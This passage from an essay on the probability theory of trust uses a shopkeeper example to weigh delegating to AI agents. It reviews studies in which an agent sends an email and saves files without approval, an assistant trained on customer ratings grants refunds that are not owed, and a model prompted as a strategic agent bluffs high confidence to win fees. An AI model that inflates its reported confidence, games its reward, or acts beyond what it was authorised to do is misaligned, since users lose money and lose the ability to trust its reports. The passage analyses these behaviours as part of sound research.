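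Open-ended trust can be rational even when the conditions for universal delegation aren't met. Universal delegation requires Bob's choice to be at least as good as Alice's own in every problem, and hardly anyone meets the conditions for it. Herrmann and colleagues think the theorems help explain why handing everything over to AI systems might be a mistake, however capable they are. But most trustors don't need universal delegation. The collector is abroad when the pipe bursts and can't take back his neighbour's decision, so it doesn't matter whether he would have chosen better. His alternative was to leave the albums in an empty flat. Across the things that might happen in a month, she has to do better than leaving the albums unattended, and she can do that even if her priorities are rather different from his.

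The shopkeeper has more alternatives. She could let the agent handle some of the mail and forward the rest, or pay a friend to do it. The theorems give her a good reason not to hand over the whole mailbox just because the agent handles most of it better than she does.

The model only partly answers the argument from uncertainty. Alice doesn't know which decision problem will come up, but she has a list of the possible ones and a probability for each. The shopkeeper's list leaves out some of the problems she could face. Listing situations instead of results is probably easier for her because she can consult years of old mail, but the list would still miss a letter unlike any she has received.

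Herrmann and colleagues also assume that Bob consistently maximises expected value by his own standards. They accept that an AI system may not, since its preferences may change with the context, but argue that this makes delegation harder still. They suggest that a trustor could learn by trying both options, delegating and deciding for herself, and comparing the results. In their simulations, a standard learning method always found the better choice if the payoffs didn't vary much. Like Gambetta's small trials, learning this way is less useful when the stakes are high.

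### Limiting what can go wrong

Even if the shopkeeper can't say what might happen, she can restrict it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, develops this approach into a framework for handing tasks to AI agents. It defines trust much as Gambetta does, as a degree of belief, but here the belief is that the trustee can carry out a task in line with "explicit constraints and implicit intent". Implicit intent covers the collector's wish to keep his albums dry, which he never had to state.

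Delegation can take the form of atomic execution, in which an agent follows strict instructions for a narrow task, or open-ended delegation, in which it can break up an objective and pursue its own sub-goals. How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on whether its actions can be undone. Someone can throw away a draft email or reverse a label on a database entry, but sending an email, deleting a database or making a financial trade may be impossible to undo.

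Permissions can limit an agent's discretion. Tomašev and colleagues would give suitable agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the current task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. An agent that passes part of its task to another agent should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. The system should automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if the agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

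The shopkeeper could let the agent read and sort everything, draft any reply, send only confirmations of opening hours and orders, and pay known suppliers up to a fixed sum. Suppose these limits mean that nothing the agent does can cost her more than 2,000 euros. The unknown line in her table then has a worst case. With a probability of 0.02, it subtracts at most 40 euros, and the arrangement is worth at least 214 euros. She no longer needs an exact figure for it either. If q is the chance of something she hasn't thought of, and it comes out of the chance that all goes well, delegating is worth at least

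300 × (0.92 − q) − 16 − 2,000q = 260 − 2,300q

This is positive as long as q is below about 0.11, or one in nine. She may be able to say that a surprise is less likely than that even if she couldn't say whether its probability is 0.02 or 0.04.

This is the most useful answer to the argument from uncertainty for someone who has to decide, but the safeguards make the agent somewhat less useful to her. Furlong reports a version of Coleman's rule, by John Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz, that accounts for such losses by subtracting the cost of safeguards from G. The wholesaler's letter will wait in a drafts folder until she comes home, and the offer may have expired by then. If the agent asks her to approve everything instead, she may start approving without reading, a danger that Tomašev and colleagues warn about and call alarm fatigue.

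The figure of 2,000 euros is also uncertain, because a limit on payments doesn't stop the agent from sending a rude confirmation to her best customer or quoting private letters to the wrong person, and a sent email can't be taken back. Tomašev and colleagues propose stopping points in long chains of delegation, where an agent must either accept full liability for whatever happens further along or stop and ask the person in charge for authority. They don't test these measures.

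The framework mainly reduces discretion. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and they would divide any task that is too subjective or complicated to check into smaller ones until someone can. "Look after my albums" would become a list of inspections that probably wouldn't include a burst pipe. The shopkeeper who sets limits needs less trust, as Gambetta would expect, but any freedom the agent keeps within those limits is still a matter of judgement.

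### Good results from unauthorised acts

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, studied how people react when an agent uses its freedom. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots but had little experience with agents. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated each task on several scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings on three of those scales.

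| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Pochampally and colleagues found that students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task. Students also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule, where the difference was not significant. Yet the researchers had classed the file check as the task with the highest stakes. A student could look at the file before submitting it, but the agent sent the email without showing it to anyone. All 20 students commented on this, and 18 said they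 had wanted a preview.

Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". People feel it when an agent does something they would not have authorised, even if it does it well.

A wrong result and an unauthorised act are harder to separate than this suggests. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the students' unease may have been about its quality. The email task differed from the others in several ways, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't say whether the students minded that the email was irreversible or that another person would read it. The task also told students to have the agent send the email. One of them admitted asking for this and still thought the agent should have stopped for a review,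 in case there was something to add or leave out. It is odd to call this act unauthorised, because the student had authorised sending an email and found out afterwards that this included sending one nobody had read.

As with the neighbour and the duplicate stamps, the trustor gives an instruction without knowing exactly where its limits are, and discovers one when the trustee crosses it. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to ask for explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, which would have given the student a chance to read the email first.

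A p that measures only good results would miss all this. It is better to give the overstep its own loss, A, which the student bears whether or not the email is good, than to count every overstep as a failure, which would treat a good email sent without asking as no better than a bad one. This changes the threshold to (L + A)/(L + G), as giving up control did. If a good email saves the student 5 euros' worth of time and a bad one does 20 euros' worth of harm, the threshold is 20/25 = 0.80. If the student would pay 3 euros to avoid having an email go out unseen, it rises to 23/25 = 0.92, and a student who puts p at 0.9 should write the email alone. If the agent showed the draft first, A would be zero, and 0.9 would be enough even if the student never corrected a word.

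## Whether one probability can stand for different reasons to trust

The student who put p at 0.9 was judging how often the agent would write a good email, without considering why it might write a bad one. Critics of the probability account think the reason for the failures also matters, because the right decision can differ between two trustees with the same p.

### Two assistants with the same record

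Suppose the shopkeeper tries out two AI assistants on small refund claims. A good reply saves her 10 euros, so G is 10. A bad one leaves her 40 euros worse off than if she had answered the claim herself, so L is 40 and the threshold is 0.8. Each assistant gets 90 replies in 100 right, so delegating to either is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 euros a reply.

The erratic assistant misreads about one request in ten, whatever the request is about. The ratings assistant never misreads a request, but its maker trained it to choose the reply customers will rate highest, so it agrees to every refund. That is right for the nine customers in ten who are owed the money and wrong for the tenth.

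The two assistants come apart when the shopkeeper's circumstances change:

| Situation | Requests for money not owed | L | Erratic: p | Erratic: worth | Ratings: p | Ratings: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 1 in 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 | 5 |
| She sells dearer goods, and more people try their luck | 2 in 10 | 80 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −8 |
| The assistant loses points for refunds she rejects | 1 in 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
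| She opens a shop in a resort | 4 in 10 | 40 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.6 | −10 |

Higher stakes lower the ratings assistant's p because they give more customers a reason to ask for money they aren't owed. Monitoring raises it because the correct reply now scores highest. If she reported every mistake during a trial, the assistant might therefore have a perfect record that would not last once she stopped reporting. Monitoring the erratic assistant catches its errors but doesn't make them less frequent.

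The two assistants also need different remedies. If the erratic assistant's errors are independent, she can run it three times on each request and take the majority answer, which cuts its failures from 10 in 100 to about 3. This wouldn't help with the ratings assistant, which would give the same wrong answer each time.

In practice, an erratic system's success rate also varies from task to task, as Gans's bridge illustrates. It varies because some tasks are harder for the system, regardless of who gains from the result.

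### A structure of beliefs

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, the cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that the reasons for trusting are part of the trust. They agree with Williamson that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a subjective probability. But in their view, trust is a set of beliefs about a trustee in relation to a goal, and the trustor derives the probability from those beliefs.

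Suppose the shopkeeper wants a painter to finish her shop by Saturday. To trust the painter with this, she has to believe several things:

- **Competence.** The painter is able to do the job.
- **Disposition.** The painter will actually do it. Since the painter has a mind, this involves believing that she intends to do the work, that she won't drop it for a better offer, and that she is confident she can do it.
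- **Dependence.** The shopkeeper needs the painter, or is at least better off relying on her than not.
- **Fulfilment.** The shop will be ready by Saturday, thanks to the painter.

Competence and disposition make up what Castelfranchi and Falcone call internal trust, which is trust in the painter herself. The result also depends on external conditions, such as whether the paint arrives. They combine the two in a formula, in which each term is how sure the trustor is of the belief:

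degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

The formula has no term for dependence, which plays the role that the outside option plays in Coleman's account. It has no term for the painter's self-confidence either, and Castelfranchi and Falcone don't explain why.

We can trust three painters to the same degree for different reasons. In the table below, a novice has an ability of 0.8 and a reluctant painter has an intention of 0.8, and both have an opportunity of 0.9. A third painter is skilled and keen, but her unreliable supplier lowers her opportunity to 0.72. All other terms are 1. Each remedy raises one term to 0.95.

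| Painter | At first | After a bonus (intention) | After a practice day (ability) | After the shopkeeper buys the paint (opportunity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Reluctant | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Poorly supplied | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

A shopkeeper who knew only that p was 0.72 would have no way to choose among the remedies. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that someone in this position can only hope for good luck. An economist can explain how the bonus helps, because it changes what the painter gains from finishing, but Castelfranchi and Falcone doubt that incentives can explain how the practice day helps.

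The structure also helps identify which information is relevant. In one example, a father worries about the boy who is walking his daughter home, so he asks his son, who goes to school with the boy, about the boy's character and upbringing. He doesn't ask for a probability, and he doesn't care about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. Coleman advised trustors to look for information, but his rule does not explain why the boy's character is more relevant here than his car.

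Finally, they predict that people may choose differently at the same overall probability, depending on whether the doubt is about the trustee or the circumstances. Someone might say "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed" of a friend with an impossible task, and might still bet on that friend while refusing to bet on someone he distrusts with an easy task. They offer no experiment to test this, but Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trustors demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on a draw of marbles.

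Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow a trustor to set a limit on acceptable damage that applies however unlikely the damage is. If an assistant had a one in a million chance of losing the shopkeeper 50,000 euros, the average loss would be 5 cents, and she might still refuse to use it. Her refusal would be a matter of caution, which would apply equally to a lottery.

### Whether conditional probabilities are enough

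A defender of the probability account can say that the two assistants never had the same probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and the shopkeeper can estimate one for each kind of request:

p = P(owed) × P(right reply, given owed) + P(not owed) × P(right reply, given not owed)

In the trial this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the erratic assistant and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for the ratings assistant. In the resort it gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the erratic assistant and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for the ratings assistant. With these probabilities, Coleman's rule gives the right answer for both assistants in both places. Gambetta's definition allows for a different probability in the resort, since answering refund requests there is a different action.

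Using probabilities also corrects a weakness in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, which multiplies its terms on the assumption that the beliefs are independent, even though they say that someone who trusts a person's abilities will also expect them to find opportunities. Suppose a painter is able to do the job with probability 0.8 and turns down exactly the jobs she can't do, so she is also willing with probability 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But if she is able she is certain to be willing, so the right figure is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

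This makes the rule workable for decisions, but it is less successful as a defence of the idea that trust is a probability, because the shopkeeper has to know which conditions to ask about. She could sort the requests by length, by day of the week or by the customer's surname. To think of sorting them by whether the money was owed, she has to realise that the assistant might be serving someone else's interests, which is a belief about its disposition.

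Once she has that idea, she needs very little evidence. Suppose she finds mistakes in three of 30 replies, and those three went to the only customers who weren't owed anything. If the mistakes had fallen at random, the chance of their landing on exactly those three replies would be 1 in 4,060. A count of 27 good replies out of 30 doesn't show this pattern.

She also needs a belief about the reasons when she has no records. Her trial doesn't show how the ratings assistant behaves in a resort, so she can predict that only by understanding why it failed at home.

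The defender could also answer that trust is only the final number, just as a doctor's prognosis depends on a theory of the disease without being that theory. That is a consistent way to use the word. But two people who put p at 0.9 for different reasons would then trust an assistant equally, and would disagree as soon as it moved to the resort. A full list of conditional probabilities would show the difference between them, but someone who has such a list has most of what Castelfranchi and Falcone mean by a structure of beliefs. The defender therefore has to concede their main point, that one number is too little to describe a person's trust, but can still express the missing parts as probabilities.

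It is harder to say which beliefs a person should have about a program. In *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science* (2020), Castelfranchi and Falcone say that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as each other, but still reject reducing trust to a simpler idea. It would be a mistake to believe that a drill has intentions. But a belief about what a system's training rewarded serves the same purpose as a belief about intentions, because it helps the shopkeeper predict when the system's replies will stop suiting her.

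### How people revise their estimates

The reason for a failure should also affect how far a person generalises from it. If the shopkeeper finds that an assistant gives in to customers over refunds, she should expect it to give in over late deliveries too. If it only misreads refund requests, she learns less about how well it does other tasks, such as translating a menu.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people carry estimates from one task to the next. They analysed results from 240 US adults, who each did three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI assistant. The tasks were spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied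 the order of the tasks.

Each task had ten rounds. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 points in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry beliefs over when they should start afresh, but their further tests make the effect look smaller. Some people think well of AI in general and give high estimates for everything, and when the researchers compared each person only with themselves, they found no significant carry-over. The researchers also controlled the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, which had a small effect. People who had just seen it get 90% right started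 about 5 points higher than those who had seen it get 30% right.

Whether people should start afresh is also debatable. Participants did not know that the researchers had scripted each task separately, and a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence of how well its makers built it, so a small adjustment seems reasonable.

Biswas and colleagues also compared people's revisions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If an estimate of 0.7 carries as much weight as nine earlier observations, one wrong answer should lower it to 0.63. People moved in the right direction but about half as far, which would put them at about 0.66 in this example. The researchers measured how much weight each person gave the starting estimate by asking what the person would think after one right answer and after one wrong one. Many of these answers were inconsistent,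 and the strictest analysis used 3,430 revisions from 7,200 rounds.

Participants were more likely to delegate when they gave the AI a higher chance of being right, but the link was loose. A 10-point rise in their estimate multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2, which would raise an even chance to about 55%. Under Coleman's rule, participants should delegate whenever they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, assuming a right answer earns the same whoever gives it. Their self-confidence should then matter about as much as their belief in the AI, in the opposite direction. In the analysis that included both, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, so the rule describes the general pattern fairly well.

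Even at the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, the odds that people would delegate a picture question were about three times the odds for a grammar question. They may have felt less able to answer picture questions themselves, or they may have been responding to something other than accuracy. Estimates also varied with people's general trust in automation. Those who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of that trust gave estimates about 8 points higher before seeing any answers.

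### When the system reports its own confidence

Participants in that experiment learned whether the AI was right even when they had answered the question themselves. Outside the laboratory, a user often finds out only if she delegates, and she may have to rely on the system's own confidence estimate.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models delegation to an agent that gains from being used. In each of two rounds, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent succeeds with probability 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one. It knows which kind it has, and reports either high or low confidence. Compared with doing the task herself, the user gains 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 if the agent succeeds and loses 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60 if it fails, so Coleman's threshold is 0.60.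 She should therefore delegate the easy tasks and do the hard ones herself.

Some agents are honest and report what they know. The others are strategic and want as many fees as possible, whether or not they succeed. The user doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, or how often the agent gets easy tasks.

Honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed that all agents were honest, she would put any failure after a high report down to bad luck, so a strategic agent could report high on a hard task, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing. How much it bluffs in the first round depends on its reputation:

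- If its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.
- If one failure would cost it the next fee, it bluffs on every hard task only if it cares enough about the present. Bluffing gains the fee now and loses the next one with probability 0.85. It is therefore worthwhile if the weight on the present fee is more than 0.85 times the weight on the next, or about 0.46 when the weights add up to 1.
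- A more patient agent with the same reputation bluffs some of the time. It can't stop entirely, because the user would then blame failures on bad luck and bluffing would be free again.

Arghal and colleagues also find equilibria in which strategic agents hide easy tasks by giving low reports, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

One experiment tested the theoretical model on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model from 2025. The prompt set out the payoffs, described gpt-oss-120b as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true, and stated its real chance of success. A formula took the place of the user. Over 4,000 runs, gpt-oss-120b reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

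| If the agent fails, its reputation | Weight on the present fee | Bluffs on hard tasks in equilibrium | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 0.05 to 0.45 | 100% | 59% |
| Survives | 0.65 | 100% | 75% |
| Is lost | 0.05 to 0.45 | 57% on average | 56% |
| Is lost | 0.65 | 100% | 69% |

The close match in the third row is partly luck. The equilibrium rate there runs from 14% to 93% depending on what the user believes, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. Elsewhere the model bluffed less than the theory predicts. Arghal and colleagues trace this shortfall to the payoffs the model wrote down before choosing. Those payoffs implied a 68% chance that the user would act on a high report even when she was certain to, and they included less than half of the next fee even when that fee was safe. When the payoffs favoured one report, the model chose it 95% of the time.

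In a second test, the model estimated its chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked plainly, it was 82% confident on average and got 73% right. Inside the game, its average confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Among answers it rated at 90% or more, 87% were correct when it was asked plainly and 74% were correct inside the game.

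This evidence comes from one model whose prompt spelled out the incentive, so it doesn't show that commercial assistants exaggerate when they aren't told what they stand to gain. The results also varied widely with the prompt's wording. Across five versions, the share of hard tasks with a high report ranged from 56% to 86%.

The user's loss is calculated from the measured reports, with no real users involved. A user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. Knowing how often the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because she could discount every high report by the right amount but still couldn't tell which ones came from hard tasks.

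### An estimate that depends on the decision

Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the walker's chance of rain, but in the confidence game, the chance that a high report is accurate depends on what the user does with such reports.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so if a high report gets the agent the job, every strategic agent will make one. If half of all tasks are easy, the user's estimate after a high report is 0.15 + 0.70/(2 − h), where h is the share of agents she thinks are honest.

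| Share she thinks honest | p if every report were truthful | p if she acts on high reports | Should she delegate on a high report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.56 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | Yes |

Suppose she thinks 30% of agents are honest. If she ignored the reports, strategic agents would gain nothing by exaggerating and might as well tell the truth. High reports would then be right 85% of the time (p = 0.85), and she ought to act on them. But once she did, strategic agents would exaggerate, p would fall to 0.56, and she ought to stop. She can't estimate p first and then use it to decide, as Coleman's trustor does, because p depends on what she decides.

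She can still use the rule if she puts in the probability that would hold under her policy of acting on high reports. That probability is 0.56, which is below 0.60, so she should do the task herself. This is again a conditional probability, and to work it out she needs a view about how many agents are honest and what the others want.

Deciding to trust a person can also raise p because, as Castelfranchi and Falcone point out, it may give him a motive not to disappoint or a chance to show what he can do. Suppose the shopkeeper puts the probability that a new assistant will handle the till honestly at 0.75 if she relies on him and 0.6 if she makes a show of watching him. With a threshold of 0.7, she should rely on him, although an estimate made while she was watching would have fallen below the threshold.

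In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user can't change what the agent earns. If she could pay the 0.10 only for successes and charge a penalty of 0.02 for failures, an agent that bluffed on a hard task in the last round would earn 0.15 × 0.10 − 0.85 × 0.02 = −0.002 on average. It would do better to report low, and a high report would again mean a 0.85 chance of success, whether or not she acted on it.
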